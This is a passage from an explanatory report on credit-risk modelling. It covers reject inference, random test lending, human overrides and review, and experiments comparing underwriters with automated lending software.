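Human overrides can break the assumption behind extrapolation and reweighting. Suppose 200 referred applicants look identical in the bank's data, and 14 percent of them would default. An underwriter phones them all and approves the 50 who have good explanations for their recent missed payments. Four of the 50, or 8 percent, default. She has chosen well, since 24 of the other 150, or 16 percent, would have defaulted.

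But she never recorded the explanations. A developer later sees 50 loans with an 8 percent default rate and builds a model that gives all such applicants a PD of 8 percent, which is too low because the underwriter's skill reduced defaults among the loans she approved. If the bank then approves the next 200 automatically, it will expect to earn $51,200 but will lose about $30,400.

Staff can cause the same problem by refusing applicants the model would approve. Kozodoi and colleagues mention that staff may do this to applicants with a County Court Judgment, an English or Welsh court order over an unpaid debt. If the model's data omit the judgments, the remaining borrowers make the whole group of similar applicants look safer than it is.

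The bank can fix much of this by having underwriters record the evidence behind each decision as data, for instance "missed payments during hospital stay, documents seen". Developers can then compare applicants in similar circumstances, which they can't do from a note reading only "approved on judgement".

### Does reject inference work?

Bücker's study is the newest test and the most discouraging. It revisits an analysis of the German bank's data that he published with colleagues in 2013. The bank had accepted 4,000 of its 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. The earlier analysis used a "shadow variable" rather than assuming that outcomes were missing at random. Such a variable helps predict default but has no separate influence on approval, so analysts can use it to work out how far approval depended on creditworthiness that the recorded data miss.

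The team had chosen to use the number of months an applicant had lived at her current address. This had almost no influence on approval, as required, but Bücker now finds that it hardly predicted default either. It scored 0.33 on a test of predictive strength, where his standard is 10. The 2013 estimate implied that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for those who would repay. Bücker's new 95 percent range for this figure is 1.6 to roughly 630,000, and he warns that even this may not have the stated accuracy.

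None of the bank's 13 characteristics met both requirements, and neither did any of the six he tested at Lending Club. He argues that we should expect this, because a lender that approves applicants based on a model of default will use any characteristic that helps predict default, so the useful ones all influence approval. Overrides don't solve the problem, because they give characteristics more ways to affect who gets a loan.

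Bücker also reports a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that when lenders retrain models repeatedly, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of target cases that a model correctly identifies. If 95 of 100 borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95 percent accurate but identifies none of the defaulters.

Some checks on refused applicants can pass even when the refusals were mistaken. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model built on approved applicants to 264 refused ones and took the results as evidence that the refusals had been data-driven and not arbitrary. But if the model makes the same mistake as the people who refused the applicants, its results will also support the mistaken refusals.

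Kozodoi and colleagues had much better data, a sample of 1,967 small loans that Monedo, an online lender in Spain, had approved at random. They trained models on Monedo's ordinary data, using nine methods to correct for the refusals, and tested them on the random sample. The table shows some of the results when the lender approves the safest 20 to 40 percent of applicants. A loan counts as bad if it was delinquent for at least three consecutive months.

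| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans per 100 approved |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9 |
| Label them all as bad | 31.4 |
| Label them by bureau score | 25.1 |
| Parceling | 24.0 |
| Two-step Heckman model | 23.8 |
| Reweighting | 23.5 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1 |

The Heckman model estimates approval and default together to allow for hidden information that affects both. Bias-aware self-learning, the team's own method, excludes the refused applicants who are most and least like approved borrowers. From the rest, it labels only those for whom a simple regression gives a confident prediction, and adds them to the training data in stages. In simulations, the Heckman model did better than bias-aware self-learning only when overrides affected more than about a fifth of applications.

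Only four of the nine corrections had a better average rank across four measures than ignoring the refused applicants, and most of the gains were small. The team found that correcting the test helped more than correcting the model. Their testing method assigns each refused applicant a random outcome based on her old PD, tests the model on all applicants, and averages the results over many draws. Its estimates of the bad-loan rate were typically off by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a test on approved borrowers alone. Assuming loans of $375 and a loss of half the money owed on default, the team estimated that better testing was worth $29.27 a loan and better training $2.97.

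Kozodoi and colleagues designed both of the winning methods, so an independent test would be welcome. The same is true of Chen and Åstebro (2005), who compared five approaches on real default data and found that their own approach improved classification. A review in *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) found no significant improvement in any earlier study of reweighting.

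### Evidence from other lenders and other underwriters

Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have records of those loans. Suppose 900 of our bank's 2,000 refused applicants got a similar loan from a competitor, and 108 of them defaulted. Even if the bank assumes nothing about the other 1,100, the range of possible default rates for all 10,000 applicants narrows from 1.6–21.6 percent to 2.7–13.7 percent.

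To narrow it further, the bank would have to assume that the 900 resemble the 1,100, which is doubtful because another lender chose them. The loan terms may also differ, and a borrower who defaulted at 30 percent interest might have repaid at 12 percent. The 2019 review adds that buying these records is unrealistic for some lenders.

A bank that can afford only some of the records should choose them carefully. Mansouri experimented on loans with known repayments, hiding some outcomes and then recovering about 16 percent of them. Choosing the cases that mattered most removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors, compared with 16 percent for random choice. His method looks up outcomes that already exist, so it suits bureau searches better than new lending.

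Differences between underwriters also provide evidence about missing outcomes. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with using disagreement between decision-makers to put bounds on these outcomes. Suppose two underwriters each receive 1,000 randomly assigned files. The strict one approves 700, of whom 21 default, and the lenient one approves 900, of whom 37 default. The lenient underwriter's 200 extra approvals brought 16 extra defaults, a rate of 8 percent. At that rate the bank earns $256 a loan on average, so the strict underwriter is refusing profitable loans.

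This works only if the allocation is random and the lenient underwriter would also approve everyone the strict one does. If the bank sends difficult files to its most experienced staff, the comparison fails. It also provides no evidence about the 100 or so applicants in each batch whom both underwriters would refuse, or about people the software refuses before any underwriter sees them.

### Lending to a few of them anyway

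The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the bank would normally refuse. Ditrich's *Selection Bias Reduction in Credit Scoring Models* lists this as one way to reduce the bias. The bank then only has to assume that future applicants will resemble the sample, not that refused applicants resemble approved ones.

Suppose the bank makes 200 such loans and 15 percent default. With the same $800 gain and $6,000 loss per loan as before, the expected result is

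$$170\times 800-30\times 6000=-44{,}000$$

The bank pays $44,000 for the information, less than 1 percent of the $5.3 million it expects to earn on its 8,000 ordinary loans. It learns that the default rate among refused applicants is probably between 10 and 20 percent, which puts the rate for all applicants between about 3.6 and 5.6 percent. Before the experiment, the rate for all applicants could have been as high as 21.6 percent.

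However, the range of 10 to 20 percent includes the break-even rate of 11.8 percent, so the bank still can't be sure that refusing these people as a group is right. If it instead takes all 200 from the 500 whom the challenger would approve, it will learn less about the whole group but get a clearer answer about whether to approve those 500. If the challenger's predictions are right, about 12 of the 200 will default, the bank will earn $78,400, and the plausible range of roughly 3 to 9 percent will be safely below break-even. If their true default rate is 15 percent, the bank again loses $44,000, but it avoids adopting a model that would lose more.

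The serious objection is that the bank would be lending to people it expects to struggle. Thirty of the 200 would default, and they could face debt collectors and years of damaged credit. The $44,000 does not include that harm. The other 170 would get a loan they wanted and could repay, and later applicants like them might be approved too. But the people who default would bear the harm, while the bank and future borrowers would get most of the benefit from what the bank learns.

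At Monedo, 66 percent of the random loans went bad, compared with 39 percent of those it had approved normally. The random sample included people Monedo would have accepted anyway. If it normally accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, as Kozodoi and colleagues say, then roughly 73 to 84 percent of the random loans to people it would have refused went bad. Random lending at those odds is hard to defend as a favour to the borrowers, even though it also showed that perhaps one in five of those refusals would have been a mistake.

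A bank can reduce the harm by offering smaller loans, leaving out anyone whose income plainly can't cover the payments, and stopping early if arrears climb, but each precaution makes the sample less like the people the bank refuses. The bank can also vary the odds of approval, accepting perhaps one in five refused applicants near the cut-off and one in fifty well below it. If it records those odds, analysts can use them to reweight the results instead of having to estimate each applicant's chance of approval.

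## Where people review, approve and override

The model and the policy rules settle most consumer applications, but people at the bank can change the result at several points. Staff check documents, decide referred cases, approve exceptions to policy and sign off loans that are too large for a colleague to approve alone. They also review samples of automatic decisions for errors and set the cut-offs that apply to all applicants.

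Some people approve individual loans, and others supervise software that approves them. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call the first arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and the second "human-on-the-loop". An underwriter who decides our applicant's referred case is in the loop because the bank pays out nothing until she decides. An analyst who samples last week's automatic approvals is on the loop, and he may find a mistake only after the customer has spent the money.

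Kandikatla and Radeljić's framework reserves human-on-the-loop monitoring for low-risk systems. Banks use it for most unsecured consumer loans. Each loan poses little risk to the bank, but a refusal can matter a great deal to the applicant. A bank that promises "human oversight" could mean either this monitoring or human review of each decision.

### Before the bank pays out the loan

According to the OCC, careful lenders directly verify the applicant's employer, the amount and frequency of her main income, any other income, and the value of any collateral. Suppose our applicant's payslip shows that $600 of her $5,000 monthly income is overtime, and her employer says the overtime has ended. Her debt payments of $2,202 then rise from 44 to 50 percent of her income, above the bank's 45 percent cap. A clerk who only confirms that a payslip is on file will miss this. So will a clerk who compares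 the income on the application form with the total that software extracted from the payslip, because the two figures match.

An underwriter with a referred case can ask about things the model has no data on, such as why the applicant missed two payments last year. The underwriter may also want to lend to someone who breaks a policy rule. If the bank assumed that our applicant would use her whole card limit, her debt ratio would be 45.6 percent, and somebody would have to approve an exception.

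The OCC sorts exceptions into departures from credit policy, departures from the score cut-off, and missing documents. Well-run banks specify in writing who may approve each type, and they watch for loans with several exceptions. An applicant slightly over the debt-to-income cap may be a reasonable risk, and so may one with an unverified second job. But if an applicant has both exceptions, and is close to the cap only because the second job's income is counted, the two together are much worse than either alone. Exceptions can also replace the policy, as when a branch approves everyone up to 48 percent and so raises the cap to that level without a decision by anyone authorized to change it.

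Authority limits require more senior approval for larger loans. A bank might let an underwriter approve up to $25,000 alone, require a manager's signature up to $100,000, and send anything larger to a committee. These figures are invented, and each bank sets its own. The limit has to cover a customer's total borrowing, because if staff apply it loan by loan, two $20,000 loans to the same customer will never reach the manager. A second signature may also add less scrutiny than it appears to, since the underwriter may check less carefully knowing that a manager will review the file, and a manager with many files to sign may assume the underwriter checked it.

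### After the software has decided

Banks check samples of finished work, including automatic decisions. The OCC uses "quality control" for checks that run alongside the work and "quality assurance" for those that normally come afterwards. In both cases, the checkers should not report to the people whose work they check.

A sample is more likely to miss a rare error than a common one. Suppose a fault affects 1 percent of the applications the software decides. A random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one affected case, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. If the fault affects only one application in a thousand, a sample of 300 will miss it about three times in four. Banks can improve the odds by adding cases from risky groups, such as applicants just above a cut-off, but they still need a random sample to find faults that nobody expected.

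The checker also has to recognise the error. If she reruns the model on the stored inputs, she will get the same answer even if one of them is an income with an extra zero, so she has to check the income against the payslip.

Reviewers need to sample refused applications too. The OCC's typical samples for credit risk review, an independent assessment of loan quality, include new loans, overdue loans and loans approved as exceptions, all of which are loans the bank made. Many internal auditors examine refused applications, but the purpose the OCC gives is to check whether applicants received the proper notices. A bank could therefore carry out both reviews without checking whether its refusals were sensible.

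Changing a cut-off affects far more people than any single review. If a committee lowers the score for automatic approval from 700 to 680, and 600 referrals a month fall in that range, underwriters will make 7,200 fewer decisions a year. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a credit card manual whose text dates from 2007, adjusting the cut-off is one of the most common responses to a deteriorating model, and often the easiest.

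A bank can also take on more risk without changing the cut-off. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the manual, gives raising credit limits and marketing to people with lower scores as examples. Such changes are easy to overlook, so FDIC examiners look for a chronological log of changes to underwriting.

### What makes a review real

Suppose our applicant's case reaches an underwriter as a score of 660 and a recommended refusal, with nothing else on the screen. She has less information than the model used, so she can only agree or guess. The earlier calculation valued a review by how far it could change the PD, but she has no good reason to change it here, so the bank spends $40 on a review that adds only her signature. To add more, she needs the application, the payslips, the credit report, the main reasons for the score, and permission to contact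 the applicant.

The underwriter also needs enough time for each review. If she has 40 minutes per application and applications double without new hires, she has only 20, and she will probably drop the call to the applicant's employer first. Managers can detect this by recording review times. A median that falls to three minutes at the end of every month suggests that the bank has largely automated those decisions without saying so.

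Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that reviewers need enough authority to question a system's output instead of deferring to it. An underwriter may formally have that authority and still rarely use it. If agreeing with the model takes one click, while disagreeing takes a page of explanation and a manager's signature, she will probably agree in most borderline cases. Asking for a short reason either way would make the effort more equal. The reason should be something a colleague can check, such as "Employer confirmed base pay of $5,000" rather than "good customer".

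The hardest condition to meet is that staff should not suffer for justified disagreement. An underwriter who approves a borrower against the model's advice has made a visible mistake if he defaults, but nobody will ever know if she refuses someone who would have repaid, so a cautious employee will refuse. Managers can reduce this pressure by judging her on groups of loans. Among 100 borrowers with a true probability of default of 14 percent, about 14 will default however carefully she chose to accept that risk, and a manager who demands an explanation for each one will teach her to stop lending. Pay can instead encourage underwriters to approve loans, and the OCC treats rewards for loan volume at the expense of quality as a red flag.

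Kandikatla and Radeljić also mention the "moral crumple zone", a phrase from research on medical AI, where doctors and patients may take the blame for a system's failures. An underwriter who has three minutes and a score is in much the same position, because her name is on the decision but she had little chance to improve it.

### Overrides below and above the cut-off

A low-side override approves someone below the cut-off, and a high-side override refuses someone above it. Regulators generally measure both against the score alone. Suppose an applicant scores 720, above the cut-off, but the bank's rules exclude her because of a recent bankruptcy. Refusing her counts as a high-side override under the OCC's definition, even though no one exercised any judgement. It is not an override under the definition used here, which compares the human decision with the combined outcome of the model and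 the rules. To learn about its staff's judgement from overrides, a bank first has to separate the refusals its rules required from the decisions its staff made themselves.

Reason codes record why staff overrode the model. The FDIC distinguishes informational overrides, where staff learn something the score does not include, from policy overrides, where management has made a special rule for certain applications. It calls overrides based on judgement instead of the model "intuitional". FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* recommends a code for every override and advises against vague ones such as "miscellaneous", because analysts cannot evaluate them.

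Suppose 10,000 people apply and 4,000 score below the cut-off. The software refuses 3,000 of these outright and sends 1,000 to underwriters with a recommended refusal. The underwriters approve 400. Staff also refuse 120 of the 6,000 applicants above the cut-off.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 520 / 10,000 | 5.2% |
| High-side overrides | 120 / 6,000 | 2% |
| Low-side overrides | 400 / 4,000 | 10% |
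| Low-side overrides among files reviewed | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |

The first three rates follow the FDIC's formulas. The fourth does not, but it is the one that measures how often underwriters disagreed with the recommended refusals they reviewed.

The choice of denominator matters when a bank caps its override rate. According to an undated answer on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, OCC examiners were rumoured to look for possible discrimination when overrides exceeded 10 percent, but the written examination procedures contained no such rule. Our bank's override rate is about half that limit, exactly on it or four times over it, depending on the denominator.

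Banks typically limit exceptions by number or dollar value per month, according to the OCC. A rigid cap can lead an underwriter to refuse a good applicant late in the month because colleagues have used up the allowance, or to record the override as something else. The OCC adds that most banks analyse exceptions more closely once they reach a set volume, which seems a better use of a limit than blocking further exceptions.

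The FDIC compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off at all, though it accepts a temporary rise while staff get used to a new system. It also treats having almost no exceptions as a warning sign, because the policy may be too vague for anyone to break.

Auditors can check whether the evidence for a code is in the file, and whether one branch or officer accounts for most of the overrides. Reviewing overrides can also help a bank check for equal treatment, which a later section covers, and learn how the loans turned out. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told bank managers to review the performance of overrides and listed excessive overrides among the problems examiners had found. The OCC withdrew that guidance in April 2026, but a bank still has to review how overrides perform if it wants to know whether its underwriters make good decisions.

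The codes must stay on the loans for this to be useful. Suppose a bank codes 100 loans as missing a payslip and deletes the code whenever a customer later sends one. After a year, the coded group contains only the customers who never sent a payslip, so its default rate is a poor measure of the original decision to lend without one.

### Did the underwriters beat the model?

The 400 loans that underwriters approved below the cut-off have now reached the end of their terms. The model had given each a PD of 14 percent, so the bank expected 56 defaults, and 44 occurred. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

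$$\sqrt{400\times 0.14\times 0.86}\approx 6.9$$

The underwriters' loans had 12 fewer defaults than predicted, a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations. If these borrowers' true default rate were 14 percent, a result at least this good would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

Defaults are not independent, though. With the correlation of 0.002 from the section on back-testing, the standard deviation rises to 9.3 and the result falls to 1.3 standard deviations. Even with 1,600 loans from the same year and the same 11 percent default rate, the result would be only about 1.7 standard deviations.

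Comparing the underwriters' approvals with the loans the software approved in the same months is more informative. If the software's loans also had about a fifth fewer defaults than predicted, either the economy was better than expected or the model overstated every borrower's risk, and the result is not evidence of the underwriters' skill. If the software's loans defaulted at the predicted rate, the evidence that the underwriters' judgment helped is stronger.

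The bank can also divide the 400 loans by reason code.

| Recorded reason | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer confirmed higher income | 150 | 21 | 12 |
| Documents explained missed payments | 150 | 21 | 14 |
| Underwriter's general impression | 100 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 400 | 56 | 44 |

The underwriters did well when they had found new information and somewhat worse than the model when they relied on impressions. The groups are small, and chance could easily explain the four extra defaults in the third group, but the pattern makes sense because an employer's letter contains information that was missing from the model's data.

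The underwriters beat the model, but their reviews still lost the bank money. At the earlier figures of $800 earned on a repaid loan and $6,000 lost on a default, the 400 loans made $20,800. Reviewing the 1,000 files to find them cost $40,000, so the bank would have been $19,200 better off refusing all 1,000 without review. If it had made only the 300 loans based on new information, it would have made $23,200 after review costs. The bank found this pattern in hindsight, so it should check whether the pattern holds in the next vintage before changing its rules.

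The same test is impossible for the 120 people whom staff refused above the cut-off, because they have no loans. The OCC reports that simpler community banks generally track only low-side overrides, so they do not count refusals like these. FICO suggests that a bank with many high-side overrides should approve a small portion of them to see how they perform.

Suppose the bank excludes anyone it suspects of fraud and approves 40 of the 120 at random, and the model's PD for those 40 is 5 percent. If the model is right, about two will default and the bank will earn $18,400. If the underwriters are right and the true PD is 20 percent, about eight will default and the bank will lose $22,400. Approving these applicants is easier to justify than lending to people whom the model also rates as bad risks, but the borrowers who default will still be worse off for having taken part.

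### Who judged what in a corporate loan

Corporate lenders usually have too few defaults to test their credit officers this way. They rely more on the credit file, which holds the evidence for each decision, and on the credit memo, in which staff make the case for the loan. AI tools now draft some of these memos. According to Legal 500, a good memo explains why the deal makes sense, which risks matter, how the lender has reduced them and why the loan's structure fits. An AI-generated summary can list every fact about the borrower correctly without showing which ones matter most.

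Suppose a manufacturer with $30 million of debt reports annual earnings of $8 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Its managers add back $2 million of restructuring costs, which they describe as one-off. An AI tool includes the adjustment and drafts a memo stating that debt is 3 times earnings, within the bank's maximum of 3.5. The credit officer notices similar "one-off" costs in each of the past three years and removes the adjustment. Debt is now 3.75 times earnings, so the loan needs an exception or a different structure.

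If the bank keeps only the final memo, nobody can tell whether the officer or the tool caught a problem. The file should therefore include the tool's draft, the source documents, the officer's changes and her reasons for them, and the names of the people who approved the loan. Legal 500 expects someone to eventually ask what the tool reviewed, ignored and assumed, and where human judgement came in. Errors in the generated text, which a later section discusses, are another reason to keep the sources.

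A file can be complete even when the review was weak. An officer who starts from a fluent draft may improve its wording without questioning its conclusions. A bank could ask her to write down the main risks and her own recommendation before she opens the draft, so that the committee can see whether the draft changed her view.

Some banks also use AI to monitor borrowers after lending, and each alert leaves a dated record that the bank was warned. Legal 500 points out that these records may become evidence in a bankruptcy or a dispute between lenders, although an alert does not automatically mean the bank legally knew of the problem. Staff need to record who read each alert and how the bank responded. If a tool sends hundreds of false alarms, staff will start ignoring serious alerts, and the bank's records will show that they were ignored.

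### What lenders say people still decide

Named lenders have said little publicly about human review. According to a U.S. News article republished by WTOP, Univest Bank and Trust uses AI on complex tax returns but leaves the decision to a person. Univest's Brian Grzebin doubts that AI will learn to ask the questions that bring out what a homebuyer wants and needs. He also thinks some borrowers will need a person to explain which documents to provide. George Taylor of M&T Bank says AI should not replace "the human experience".

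The two bankers mostly argue for keeping people in customer service, and many customers would agree. In a 2026 survey by the financial services company Cotality, 55 percent of homebuyers preferred to work with a human when getting a mortgage, up from 46 percent in a similar survey a year earlier. But a helpful loan officer may have no say in whether the bank lends.

*Why a hybrid approach works best for AI in credit risk modelling* (Lu, 2026), an opinion article on Risk.net, presents a chief risk officer's view that governance limits full automation. Online lenders have moved closer to full automation. Better's median decision time is under three minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to read a tax return first. At Univest a person decides, but Grzebin does not say whether the decision-maker reads the return itself or only the summary. Someone who sees only the summary is unlikely to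 notice anything the software left out.

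## Whether human review improves credit decisions

A human underwriter can correct a model's mistake or replace a good estimate with a worse one. Counting overrides does not show which happens more often, so researchers have compared loan outcomes when people have more or less influence over the decision. Two large field experiments seem to disagree. Lenders in one did better once they could adjust a model's recommendation, while software in the other did better than the underwriters it replaced.

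### Letting lenders adjust a recommendation

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with 428 lenders on Credit2B, a platform that scores business customers for their suppliers. The lenders were trade creditors, suppliers that let customers take goods now and pay later, usually without interest. Credit2B's neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit line. From November 30, 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders could also use a slider to raise or lower that line. The platform told them to use it when they had private information about a customer.

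The other lenders could still depart from the recommendation if their company's controls allowed it. Across the sample, actual lending differed from the recommended line by 62 percent on average, so the experiment compared more and less human discretion rather than people with a machine. After the slider appeared, the gap between actual and recommended lending grew 18 percent more among the lenders who had it. These lenders did not lend more in total, but they made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

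Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13 percent more at the lenders with the slider than at the others, and fewer of their loans went to debt collectors. But "default" here meant going from current one month to up to 30 days late the next, which is much milder than default on a bank loan.

The gain came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. Costello and colleagues found no detectable benefit from the extra discretion for public companies or for private ones with accounts. This suggests that people help when they have information that isn't available to the model. The team chose these subgroups based on earlier theory but did not preregister them, so the pattern needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

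Discretion made payment performance worse among customers whom many suppliers wanted. Sales orders grew 68 percent more at the lenders with the slider. A supplier may reasonably accept some late payment to win an order. A bank has no goods to sell, so when an officer relaxes standards to win a borrower, the bank gets only interest, fees and perhaps later business in return for the risk.

There are other reasons for caution. The platform did not save the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. They could not observe whether lenders with the slider also worked harder to collect payments, and only seven lenders answered an email asking about staffing and incentives. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

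The bank employee most like these lenders is a relationship manager who knows a small private firm and hears about its new orders and disputes. A consumer underwriter usually first learns about an applicant from the file. She can get private information only by phoning the applicant's employer or asking for another document, so the result applies to her only if the bank gives her time to do that.

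### Replacing the underwriters of car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) examines a large American car lender that kept its human underwriters when it introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to human or automated underwriting. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced roughly 140,000 loans, according to the 2021 conference slides on the study. Most borrowers had poor credit records. Car dealers arranged the loans and chose among offers from competing lenders, so the underwriters had to set a price as well as judge the risk.

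The software's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit (29.1 percent of the sum invested, compared with 26.4 percent) and defaulted 6.8 percent less often (about 21.9 percent of the time, compared with 23.5 percent). Part of the extra profit came from charging 0.44 percentage points more interest. But a higher rate should make a loan harder to repay, so the lower default rate is fairly good evidence that the software also judged risk better.

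The lender randomized applications, but the comparison covers only the loans it made. The software and the underwriters could accept different applicants and win different auctions, and nobody can observe how applicants who didn't borrow from this lender would have repaid it. The experiment therefore measures how well each process chose and priced loans overall, not how the software and an underwriter would have rated the same borrower.

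The software's profit advantage over the underwriters was largest for the risky loans. The table, based on figures from Jansen and colleagues, shows that advantage in percentage points, with borrowers divided into quarters by credit score or by debt-to-income ratio.

| Quarter of borrowers | By credit score | By debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Second | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Third | 2.1 | 3.0 |
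| Highest | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The researchers describe human reviewers and the software as performing similarly on low-risk, simple loans. At this lender, people fell furthest behind the software on the hard cases. This counts against the usual argument for a referral band, which is that software should decide the easy cases and people the hard ones.

Still, these underwriters were competing with the software rather than reviewing its recommendations. A reviewer at our applicant's bank who sees a PD of 4 percent and then checks a payslip has both the model's estimate and a new fact. The car-loan result is a reason not to let her ignore the estimate and judge the file from scratch, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the payslip check is worth doing.

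Evidence from mortgage lending is similar. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, examined a US policy that increased reliance on algorithms for borrowers with low credit scores and high leverage. Lending to these borrowers expanded considerably with little change in default risk, so the earlier approach had probably turned away people who could repay. The effects were stronger for non-Hispanic White and higher-income borrowers.

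### When a less accurate reviewer can still help

Software can outperform underwriters overall and still benefit from their corrections. Suppose an underwriter receives 100 referred files and learns something the model didn't know in ten of them. In those ten, her judgement adds $150 a file to expected profit compared with following the model. In the other 90, she has only the data the model used and reads it less consistently, which lowers expected profit by $30 a file.

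If the underwriter decides all 100 cases on her own judgement, the bank gains $1,500 on the ten and loses $2,700 on the other 90, a net loss of $1,200 compared with using the model alone. If she follows the model except in the ten, the bank keeps the $1,500 gain and avoids the $2,700 loss. But reviewing all 100 files at $40 each costs $4,000, so the bank still loses money unless it can tell in advance which files are worth reviewing.

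In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of contribution at a financial technology company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers receive an AI recommendation and make the final decision, an arrangement much closer to a bank's referral band than the car lender's was. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendation when they used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to reduce to a database entry, such as the explanation behind a lawsuit. They added less where agency problems were greater, meaning that their own interests conflicted more with the company's.

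The company did not randomly assign soft information to loan files, though. Officers may gather it mainly when they already suspect it will matter, so requiring staff to write more comments on every file might not improve a bank's decisions. Soft information probably has even less scope to improve decisions on consumer loans, because a salaried applicant for a $10,000 loan has fewer business prospects to discuss.

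### What bank managers add to a rating

*Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) uses internal data from a large US commercial bank, covering 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard gave each customer a preliminary rating from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest). A manager then reviewed the available information and set the final rating. Managers often changed the scorecard's rating, mostly towards higher risk and occasionally by a lot, such as from 7 to 13.

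Machine-learning models could reproduce the managers' choices with more than 95 percent accuracy. The models used financial figures, which mattered most, and qualitative information in the bank's systems, including views on the quality of the borrower's management. If recorded data predict the adjustments this well, few adjustments can have depended on something only the manager knew. The bank might be able to build much of the managers' reasoning into its scorecard so that they can focus on the exceptions.

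Building managers' predictable adjustments into a model would be worth doing only if the reasoning behind them is sound. The model would reproduce managers' shared prejudices, such as one against restaurants, as well as their insights. Harding and Vasconcelos deliberately did not test whether the adjustments improved the ratings. The data contained only 359 defaults, and commercial lenders often renegotiate a troubled loan before it defaults. The researchers did find that some of the variation depended on which manager set the rating. A borrower's risk should not depend on the manager, so at least some of the adjustments were probably noise.

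Soft information may matter most when a borrower's recent accounts are misleading. In a crisis, a bank that has known a sound firm for ten years may keep lending through a terrible quarter. In *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) studied how this kind of lending interacts with AI by matching Italian banks' investments in AI for credit scoring with credit-register data from the year before and the year after the outbreak of Covid-19. Ruzzier (2025), who discussed the paper at a Bank of Spain conference, describes its question as whether AI alters the insurance that firms get from a close banking relationship in bad times.

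The Bank for International Settlements' summary of the study describes the two approaches as compatible, with AI handling verifiable data and relationships supplying the rest. That is plausible for business lending, but the study measures loan volumes and interest rates. These are evidence about whether firms keep their access to credit, and only indirectly about whether bankers who know their customers predict default better. A bank may keep lending to an old customer because it has recognized a sound business or because it is putting off a loss.

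Sudden change could also justify keeping consumer underwriters who seem uneconomic in normal years. Khoei asks why lenders differ so much in their use of automation when studies have found such advantages in it. One possible answer is that people protect a lender from shocks that were absent from the model's data. In spring 2020, a model fitted to older loans might have counted a waiter's steady income as a sign of low risk, while an underwriter could ask whether the restaurant was still open. But the underwriter might also have overreacted and refused every waiter. The case for keeping underwriters as insurance therefore needs evidence from loans made during a shock, which a bank lacks if it has not been through one with its present staff and model.

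### Pay and the temptation to approve

At the car lender, a high-risk borrower who wanted to borrow more than 125 percent of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. Human underwriters were more likely than the software to fund loans just below that limit. Those borrowers were riskier and the underwriters charged them less. Jansen and colleagues report that, after three years, the software's loans just below the limit had a default rate about 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans and earned 7.5 points more profit.

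Unlike the software, the underwriters earned commission, and an offer that the dealer rejected did not help them earn it. Pricing a risky loan cheaply at 124 percent complied with the rule and improved their chance of winning the auction.

Indarte (2021), in comments on *Rise of the Machines*, asked how much of the software's advantage came from better incentives and how much from better processing of information. If commission caused most of the damage, another lender could respond by changing how it pays underwriters, but a salary would not help if underwriters could not weigh so many facts at once. The clustering below 125 percent supports the incentive explanation, and the weaker results on complex loans support the information-processing explanation. The experiment did not vary pay, so it can't show how much each contributed.

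A bank that pays underwriters a fixed salary should expect less of the first problem, but many banks give their loan officers sales targets. Suppose an officer earns $50 for each loan. Using the earlier figures, approving a loan with a PD of 20 percent costs the bank $560 on average, but the officer still receives $50. Jansen and colleagues cite research from 2012 and 2018 that linked volume-based pay to lower lending standards and higher default rates.

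Officers can also influence a decision before the model produces its score. Jansen and colleagues cite 2013 work by Berg and others on loan officers' incentives to manipulate hard information, the recorded figures that a model uses, to get applications approved. For example, an officer might enter a monthly income of $4,600, see the software refuse the loan, and then find a reason to count overtime. She enters $5,000 and the software approves it. The records show no override because the final human decision agrees with the final score. If the loan later defaults, it looks like the model's mistake.

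A bank that stores only the final score cannot detect whether loan officers changed the inputs to raise it. The bank needs to keep every score it calculates for an application, along with the inputs and the name of whoever changed them. It can then check whether loans that took several attempts default more often than others with the same final score. Some corrections will be honest, since applicants sometimes forget to mention overtime. But that explanation becomes less likely if officers on commission make far more corrections that raise the score than corrections that lower it.

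At the bank Harding and Vasconcelos studied, officers who found new business were judged on the number of deals they completed, while separate managers set risk ratings and answered for the amount of risk the bank took. This separation removes a reason to approve bad loans, but it may create a reason to be too cautious. The managers tended to raise risk ratings, perhaps because they had noticed real dangers or because nobody praised them for lowering ratings.

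### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

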